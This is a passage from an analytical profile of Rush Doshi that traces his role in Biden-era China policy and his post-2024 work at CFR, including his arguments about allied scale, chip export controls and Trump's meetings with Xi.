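These gains nearly disappeared in February 2023, when a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States and Blinken postponed his trip. Sullivan and Wang met in Vienna that May for more than fifteen hours of talks over two days, and met three more times before Doshi left. Many White House officials later credited these talks with China's restrained reaction when Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing distrusts, won Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024. Those officials had an interest in believing the talks had worked, and Lai's party had also lost ground in the legislature, which gave Beijing another reason to stay calm.

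The summit at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 produced more. China agreed to act against companies that supply the chemicals for making fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind many American overdose deaths. It also agreed to resume military communications, which Doshi had argued in 2020 should stay open even when relations were bad. In return for the help on fentanyl, the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory that it had blacklisted over repression in Xinjiang. The two leaders also agreed to begin government talks on the risks of advanced AI systems and AI safety.

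In January 2024 Sullivan and Wang laid the groundwork in Bangkok for the AI talks. The best-known result came that November, eight months after Doshi left, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Doshi had recommended talks with China on autonomous weapons in 2020, so he would have had reason to welcome the AI talks. But the sources record his presence only at the summit where the leaders agreed to hold them, and do not credit him with the idea.

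### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022, five weeks before the Bali summit, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, the means of making them, and what it needed to build and maintain supercomputers. The main reason was AI. Officials on the NSC's technology directorate believed that AI capabilities would grow rapidly with computing power, so a modest restriction imposed early would have large effects later. Washington had previously tried to stay a couple of chip generations ahead of China, but now it sought the largest lead it could get. The administration tightened the rules a year later.

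The departments had argued about the plan for months. Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, because cutting it off would push it to build its own chip industry. Biden sided with the NSC and the Pentagon, which argued that Xi was already trying to build one and that continued sales would help China's military in the meantime.

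According to the Carnegie Endowment, the technology directorate drove the chip controls under its senior director, Tarun Chhabra, Doshi's former co-editor at Brookings. Chhabra and his colleague Chris McGuire, with the NSC's international economics team, led the search for points in the supply chain where controls would work. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) gives Sullivan a leading role. Neither account mentions Doshi in connection with the controls, and CFR's list of his achievements in government does not include them. His directorate worked with the technology directorate on the wider strategy, and Sullivan held a weekly meeting for the senior directors whose work touched on China, so Doshi very likely knew of the plan and dealt with its diplomatic effects, but there is no evidence that he designed it. He said more about chip controls after he left.

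### Did *The Long Game* guide policy?

The National Interest's *New Book Hints at Biden's Strategic Approach to China* (2021) treated the book as a preview of what the administration would do, and The Wire China later judged that the book's thesis had influenced policymakers in both parties. The Carnegie Endowment called Doshi, Rosenberger and their colleague Julian Gewirtz "key architects" of the China policy in its blurb for *Did Biden Get China Right?* (2026), an event at which Doshi spoke. This is good evidence of his standing, though event blurbs tend to flatter the speakers.

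The published strategy resembles the book. Doshi wanted the United States to rebuild its industry and technology, strengthen its alliances, and compete without trying to bring down the Communist Party, and "invest, align, compete" covers all of this. Biden's 2022 National Security Strategy also described China as having "the intent to reshape the international order", which is close to the book's thesis.

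But others had proposed much the same policy before the book came out. Sullivan and Campbell called for "competition without catastrophe" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 and put allies at the centre of their plan. Ely Ratner, later the Pentagon's senior official for the region, wrote that year about investing in innovation and protecting American technology. The Carnegie Endowment history names Doshi's book alongside these articles as a source of ideas that officials brought with them. Since Sullivan outranked Doshi and had published first, the overlap could just as easily mean that the administration hired people who already agreed.

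More distinctive pieces of the book's advice make a better test, and here the match is poor:

- **Joining Chinese-led institutions.** Doshi wanted the United States to dilute China's influence from inside. As China Focus noted in 2023, Washington was still staying out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.
- **Spending less than China.** Doshi wanted cheap ways to frustrate Chinese power. Missiles for the Philippines and a dispersed American force would suit this plan, but the Carnegie researchers found that the administration took a "maximalist approach" to military strength and never settled how much was enough.
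- **Separating cooperation from competition.** The book recommends keeping them on two tracks, a rule that The National Interest doubted anyone could uphold. China broke it after Pelosi's visit by cutting off talks on climate and drugs. The United States arguably did so too at Woodside, when it gave up a human rights measure to get help with fentanyl.

Biden's favourite theme, a worldwide contest between democracy and autocracy, seems to have been his own. The chip controls, probably his most important measure against China, came from another office and have little basis in *The Long Game*. The book may well have strengthened its readers' belief that China wanted to displace the United States, and it gave them Chinese texts to cite, but the evidence does not show that it guided policy.

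### The 2024 argument over victory

On 10 April 2024, weeks after Doshi left, Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher attacked managed competition in *Foreign Affairs*. Pottinger had been President Trump's deputy national security adviser, and Gallagher had chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China. In *No Substitute for Victory*, Pottinger and Gallagher (2024) praised the administration for strengthening alliances and restricting technology, but thought it was wasting these advantages on a temporary thaw. They argued that managed competition put meetings and stability ahead of results and gave Washington no goal. Meanwhile, China had more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and was backing Russia, Iran and North Korea.

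Pottinger and Gallagher wanted the United States to win, by which they meant that China's rulers would give up trying to defeat America and its friends, and that the Chinese people would find a way of governing themselves without repression. They denied that they were calling for forcible regime change. Their model was Ronald Reagan, whose pressure on Moscow in the 1980s they credited with ending the Cold War peacefully. They compared Biden's policy to the détente of the 1970s, when they believed American conciliation had encouraged Soviet aggression. In *The high cost of failing to contain China* (The Washington Post, 2024), they defended the article against the columnist Fareed Zakaria, complaining that he had described the risks of confronting China but not the consequences of failing to.

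Doshi answered in "The Biden Plan", one of several replies that the magazine published as *What Does America Want From China?* (Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, 2024). He wrote that Pottinger and Gallagher had got parts of the record wrong and were recommending steps that the administration was already taking. He objected mainly that they were gambling on the Communist Party's collapse. He argued that China was the first American competitor in a century with an economy more than 60 percent the size of America's, and that it was far more entangled with the world than the Soviet Union had been. Even if the party fell, a friendlier China might not follow, since the end of communism in Russia had eventually led to Putin.

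Doshi also argued that aiming to end Communist Party rule would make the rivalry a matter of survival for China's leaders and leave them "little reason to exercise restraint". He warned that a crisis might then come before the United States had rebuilt its arms industry, and that allies would refuse to follow a policy they considered reckless. He didn't expect diplomacy to settle the basic conflict, but he hoped it could provide "tactical reassurance" by telling Beijing what Washington was and was not doing on particular issues, such as Taiwan or technology, so that Beijing would not assume the worst. He thought this would help the United States compete, because the public and allies would support a government that looked responsible.

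In their rejoinder, which ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* quotes at length, Pottinger and Gallagher cited Doshi's own statement in *The Long Game* that China "repeatedly reneged on its various tactical concessions" and asked why he trusted the latest ones. They also rejected his view of what pressure would do, arguing that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable, and are easier to manage when they have to worry about problems at home.

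The quotation is a fair criticism, but a weaker one than it seems. Doshi was defending a policy that kept the export controls and the military build-up in place during talks, so it didn't depend on trusting China to keep its word. The results after Woodside were mixed, as he might have predicted. China acted on fentanyl and reacted mildly to new technology restrictions. But it also sent Russia semiconductors and other goods with military uses, though not complete weapons, despite repeated American warnings.

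Pottinger and Gallagher are right that Reagan combined pressure with diplomacy during the Cold War. But as ChinaTalk points out, the two superpowers came dangerously close to nuclear war in 1983, and Reagan later had Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate with. Xi has spoken with contempt of how Gorbachev let the Soviet Communist Party fall.

Pottinger and Gallagher's complaint about the missing end goal is harder to dismiss. Doshi replied that American aims "do not require China's political transformation", but that leaves open how much military or technological advantage would be enough. The Carnegie researchers, who mostly approved of Biden's policy, also found that the administration had not settled the military question. Pottinger and Gallagher did name an end goal, but they offered no way to control the danger if China's leaders decided to fight for their survival, and reaching the goal would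 depend mostly on people in China.

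## At the Council on Foreign Relations and Georgetown since 2024

Doshi joined CFR in April 2024, a month after leaving the White House, and became an assistant professor in Georgetown's Security Studies Program that autumn. Georgetown announced three courses for his first year, on Chinese grand strategy, China's military modernisation, and US-China competition and how to manage it.

He was still teaching the first of these in October 2025, when he spoke at *The China Challenge* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations webinar for universities. Keohane, his former thesis supervisor, asked whether China's leaders worried about being overconfident. Doshi replied that they had corrected particular mistakes, for example by attacking corruption in their armed forces after watching Russia's army struggle in Ukraine. But he thought they sincerely believed this would be China's century.

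### The CFR China Strategy Initiative

CFR launched its China Strategy Initiative later in 2024 with Doshi as director. Campbell, by then deputy secretary of state, gave the main speech at CFR's *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*. Doshi chaired a debate on strategy, and the panel included Pottinger, who had argued with him that spring over managed competition.

The announcement, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Launches Ambitious New China Strategy Initiative*, divided the work into four questions, each with its own project. A programme page from late November 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy*, gives some idea of what followed:

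- What does China think? The Open-Source Observatory was to collect, digitise and translate Chinese texts in bulk and publish them. By late 2026 the page had a different project under this question, Inside China, which analyses developments within the country, and it listed no translated collection.
- What does China do? China 360° brings together specialists from across CFR to study China's activities abroad and how other countries respond. The page did not credit any publication to it by name.
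- How should the United States compete? The China Policy Accelerator produces policy recommendations. A paper by Matthew Ferren, Adam Segal and Doshi on Chinese hacking fits this project. They want the United States to share more information about Chinese cyber campaigns, impose costs on the hackers, make networks more resilient and rebuild federal expertise. Doshi also wrote a report with Thomas Bollyky, CFR's global health director, and three others, apparently on medicine supplies.
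- How should the two countries manage competition? The Global China Forum holds conversations among American, Chinese and other experts. The page listed no results from them.

The Observatory is the project closest to Doshi's research, since it would extend the method of *The Long Game* and the earlier Brookings project. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he wanted to use AI to help rebuild a US government service that began translating foreign material in 1941 and that scholars largely lost access to in 2013. A public collection would also let critics check how he chooses his quotations, which was the main concern about his book's method.

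### Allied scale

Since leaving government, Doshi has mainly argued for allied scale, the idea that the United States and its partners should pool their economic, technological and military capacity to match China's size. He and Campbell made the case in "Underestimating China", which *Foreign Affairs* published in April 2025. Doshi updated the figures and answered some of the critics in *Balancing a Bigger China* (2026).

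Campbell and Doshi distinguish a country's size from its scale, which is its ability to use that size to become more efficient than its rivals. A company with a large home market can spread its fixed costs over more units, so each one costs less to make. A large population also supplies more engineers. A small country can lead for a time by industrialising first, but larger countries tend to overtake it once they learn its methods.

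This happened to Britain. Between 1870 and 1910 British steel production doubled to 6.5 million tons, but Germany's grew fivefold to 12 million and America's sixfold to 23 million. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half. The historian John Robert Seeley had seen the danger by 1883 and wanted Britain to bind Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa more closely to itself, but the colonies became more independent instead.

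The British example explains the problem better than it supports the solution, because the one attempt to pool capacity failed. Doshi answers that America's allies are better than colonies because they are rich, technologically advanced, and make excellent weapons. That's true, but rich and independent allies can also refuse to cooperate.

#### The numbers

According to Doshi, China has four times America's population and about twice its manufacturing capacity. It produces twice as much electricity, three times as many cars, thirteen times as much steel and twenty times as much cement. Chinese factories make nine in ten of the world's solar panels, about three in four of its batteries and two in three of its electric vehicles. Campbell and Doshi expected China's navy to grow to about 435 ships, compared with 300 for the United States.

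The comparison of total output depends on the measure. China's economy came to about $18 trillion at market exchange rates, well below America's. Campbell and Doshi prefer purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices and puts China at $30 trillion and the United States at $24 trillion by their figures. They reason that China pays for soldiers, roads and most weapons at Chinese prices. The choice is sensible for military strength, but it overstates China's ability to buy what it has to import, such as the most advanced chips.

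Some of Doshi's other figures need careful reading. He told ChinaTalk that China had about 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity, but only three times its capacity for warships, the figure that matters most in a naval contest. In a 2026 speech at Stanford, he put the overall figure at roughly 500 times, according to Heather Rahimi's report for the university's centre on China's economy. He also writes that China's manufacturing capacity exceeds that of the next nine countries combined. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that America and its partners account for half of world manufacturing and China for a third, since most of those nine countries must be partners. The two claims probably use different measures.

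The coalition in the 2026 essay consists of the United States, Canada, Mexico, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Australia and New Zealand. At purchasing power parity, its combined economy is more than twice the size of China's, or over $60 trillion if China's is $30 trillion. The United States accounts for $24 trillion of that, less than its partners combined. Doshi also says the coalition spends more than twice as much as China on defence and produces substantially more patents and highly cited research.

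Manufacturing is the closest contest. If China makes a third of the world's goods and America makes half as much as China, America makes a sixth. The coalition makes half, so America's partners together make a third, about as much as China. Washington would need half of their output on its side just to match China.

Even this lead may shrink. Campbell and Doshi cite a United Nations estimate that by 2030 China's share of global manufacturing will reach 45 percent and America's will fall to 11 percent. Countries outside the coalition, such as Brazil, Turkey and Vietnam, would account for part of the remaining 44 percent, so the coalition would lead China by less than ten percentage points, if at all.

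Adding up national output also hides several problems. European countries buy weapons mainly to deter Russia, so much of their defence spending would not help in Asia. Dozens of armed forces duplicate headquarters, training and equipment. India is not a treaty ally, and Doshi told the webinar audience that one could leave it out. A Japanese or German factory counts fully towards the coalition's total even if it would have to stop production without Chinese magnets. Doshi admitted at Stanford that the coalition's advantage was "entirely theoretical" until its members learned to use it together.

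#### What the allies would do

Doshi thinks the old alliance system treated partners as dependents that received American protection and supplied bases. He wants the United States and its allies to build up each other's capacity. Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders, whom he considers two to three times as productive as American ones, would help rebuild the US Navy. Taiwanese chipmakers would build more factories in the United States. Washington would in turn share military technology that it has usually kept to itself, as it did with nuclear submarines under AUKUS. Doshi called that agreement "a down payment" on what he has in mind.

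Some projects would not need the United States at their centre. South Korea could sell weapons to Europe, and Scandinavian countries could supply anti-ship missiles to South-East Asia. Doshi also suggested that the United States form joint missile battalions with Japan or South Korea, so that their troops could learn from each other.

The economic part begins with common tariffs and regulations against cheap Chinese goods. Doshi argues that American companies also need customers in allied countries to produce in large enough volumes, so protecting the American market alone would not be enough. Members would lower barriers among themselves, so that a French company could survive on sales to America that it would otherwise lose to a Chinese rival. He would still allow some trade with China and would accept Chinese investment with safeguards.

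He also proposes an "economic Article 5", named after the clause under which NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. If China cut off trade with one member to punish it, the others would respond together. This could discourage China from pressuring countries one at a time, but the members would first have to decide what counts as coercion and who pays for the response.

*The Long Game* advised against matching Beijing ship for ship. Doshi's emphasis has since shifted to allied scale, a plan for matching China with other countries supplying much of the capacity.

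### The objections

The members of such a coalition have different interests. Countries that sell a lot to China or rely on cheap Chinese parts would lose the most from a common tariff wall, and China could offer each of them a separate deal. When ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider asked what had held the idea back under Biden, Doshi said people saw working with allies as common sense rather than urgent. That may be part of the explanation, but it largely leaves out the members' conflicting interests.

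In his Stanford speech, he offered more practical answers. He would start with small projects, such as a joint shipyard or a contract to buy critical minerals, and assemble a different group of countries for each problem. He would use existing groups, including the G7 and the Quad of the United States, Australia, India and Japan. He would have Congress write the main commitments into law, because a new president can easily cancel executive orders. This is a realistic way to begin, but the impressive totals come from adding all the countries together, and small projects among a few countries at a time would have much less weight.

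President Trump's treatment of allies is a more immediate obstacle. In the 2026 essay, Doshi lists higher tariffs on allies, a threat to seize territory from a NATO member, and tariffs on India that exceeded those on China. He adds that Trump had been reluctant to support Japan against Chinese economic pressure.

Doshi had been more hopeful in the spring of 2025. He told ChinaTalk then that Trump could reach allied scale, using more coercion than Biden, if he negotiated eight to ten important agreements that brought allied markets together. He agreed that Biden could have pushed allies harder. He also warned that the United States could repeat the mistake of Mikhail Gorbachev, who had not expected the Soviet republics to leave. A year later, his first principle for building allied scale was to move on from the Trump era by persuading allies that the worst policies came from one leader, which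 may be difficult because American voters have elected that leader twice.

Doshi gives three reasons to think the damage is not permanent. The alternatives, such as a world divided into spheres of influence or one led by China, would leave both America and its partners worse off. The alliances have survived earlier shocks, including the Vietnam War, the end of the dollar's link to gold and the invasion of Iraq. The allies also still need American customers and weapons, and the administration has felt some of the same pressure to cooperate. In February 2026, for example, Vice President JD Vance called for a trading bloc of allies to reduce dependence on China for critical minerals.

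The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an alliance can survive a crisis without its members agreeing to share markets and retaliate together, as Doshi now asks them to do. The third is better, though governments that depend on America against their will may use the time to reduce that dependence. Doshi reports that partners are already talking openly about doing so.

Other critics think he overrates China. The research firm Rhodium Group argues that Beijing's tools for producing economic growth are "fundamentally broken" and that this gives the United States an opportunity. Ratner (2026), in *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, complained that Washington was not prepared to exploit the many anxieties of China's leaders.

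Doshi accepts that China has an ageing population, heavy debts and weak productivity, but argues that a country can slow down economically while becoming more dangerous strategically. In the 2026 essay he estimates that the shrinking population may not matter much for another ten to fifteen years. He and Campbell point out that the number of Chinese under 15 rose by more than 30 million between 2010 and 2020, and that until 2050 China will have fewer dependants per worker than Japan has now. China's total debt is about 300 percent of GDP, similar to America's, and the housing slump has led banks to lend more to industry.

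The argument about population is convincing for the next decade or so. The argument about debt is less convincing, because two countries with equal debts can differ in who owes the money and how fast their incomes are growing. Doshi conceded to ChinaTalk that the composition of the debt matters. He thought China was most likely to fail through a botched handover from Xi to a successor, but he saw allied scale as insurance in case China succeeded. That is a good reason to prepare, though it doesn't determine how much to spend.

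### Chips and AI

The October 2022 controls on selling advanced AI chips to China were still in force when Doshi left office. He has since defended such controls because he regards computing power as America's one clear lead in AI. At the October 2025 webinar, he said that China was ahead in every other part of the contest and that selling it chips would give away America's lead. He blamed the proposal to sell them on "effective lobbying" by semiconductor companies. Citing China's abundant electricity, he also said that America needed more renewable and nuclear power.

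In December 2025 Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's second-best chip, the H200, to China. The next day Doshi and three colleagues discussed the decision at a Council on Foreign Relations press briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. Doshi first argued that Trump had received nothing in return. Trump and Xi had met in Busan, South Korea, weeks earlier and settled their trade truce, and Doshi attributed the later approval largely to lobbying.

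He rejected the argument that the sales would create American jobs or pay for innovation. A Taiwanese company manufactures the chips, he said, and Nvidia could sell them to American customers instead. The second point holds only while supply is short. If Nvidia could increase production, sales to China would add revenue without taking chips from other customers.

The administration's supporters also wanted the world to run on American technology. Doshi compared this to wanting a nuclear revolution that runs on American uranium, while acknowledging that AI is not a nuclear weapon. He argued that it matters which layer of the technology a country exports. China already had the energy, the engineers and the factories that make phones and computers, and American chips would supply what it mostly lacked, the means to train and run the best models.

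Doshi worried less about American chips in Chinese missiles than about AI's effect on industry. He thinks AI will transform manufacturing and robotics, and that whoever applies it first at scale could lead the next industrial revolution, as he had told the Senate in 2020. He doubted that a rule keeping China eighteen months behind would work for long, because China could catch up by using slightly older technology across its factories.

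He also explained why China had discouraged its companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Trump had allowed earlier. He thought Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers but had also learned that refusing a poor product could bring a better offer, as seemed to have happened with the H200.

His colleagues made different arguments. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls at the NSC, estimated that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and he did not expect China to match it for about two years. Jessica Brandt preferred renting computing power to Chinese customers, because Washington could cut it off. Michael Horowitz also opposed the sale, but he offered the best argument for it, which was that no single chip is likely to decide the AI contest if it lasts a generation. This seriously challenges Doshi's view, which depends on an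 early lead in computing power producing lasting industrial gains.

### Trump's meetings with Xi

Doshi traces Trump's softer approach to China to the tariffs of 2025. Trump raised them above 140 percent, China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets, and Washington backed down because American factories needed them. China used the same threat again before the Busan meeting. At Stanford, Doshi called this the first use of an export control to force open another country's market.

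He also disputes Trump's reputation as a hawk. He told the December 2025 briefing that Trump's staff had usually been tougher on China than Trump, who in his first term had offered to lift restrictions on Huawei and ZTE to protect a trade deal. Doshi guessed that many officials, including cabinet members, opposed the H200 sale, but he presented no evidence.

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington for the first time in eleven years. Doshi published a list of ten issues to watch before the summit and assessed it the next day at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, *Unpacking the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). He said the summit fell short of already low expectations. The two governments had extended their truce for less time and agreed on fewer Chinese purchases than he had expected. They were still negotiating those purchases after the summit, which he compared to handing in a test a week late.

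Doshi thought Xi wanted to keep relations stable for the rest of Trump's term and use the time to gain more economic leverage. He could not identify an American aim beyond the meeting and its ceremony. Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and another meeting with Xi, as the truce neared its deadline (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). McGuire, but not Doshi, was on the panel for CFR's briefing that day.

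At the September briefing, Doshi also called the new AI dialogue between the two governments "thinner than expected". His colleague Kat Duffy then discussed the administration's language on AI safety, a subject on which Doshi has said little in public. His 2020 proposal on autonomous weapons came close to it, but in his statements since 2024 he treats AI almost entirely as a source of industrial and military power. He does not address in them whether advanced systems might escape human control or how developers should prevent it.
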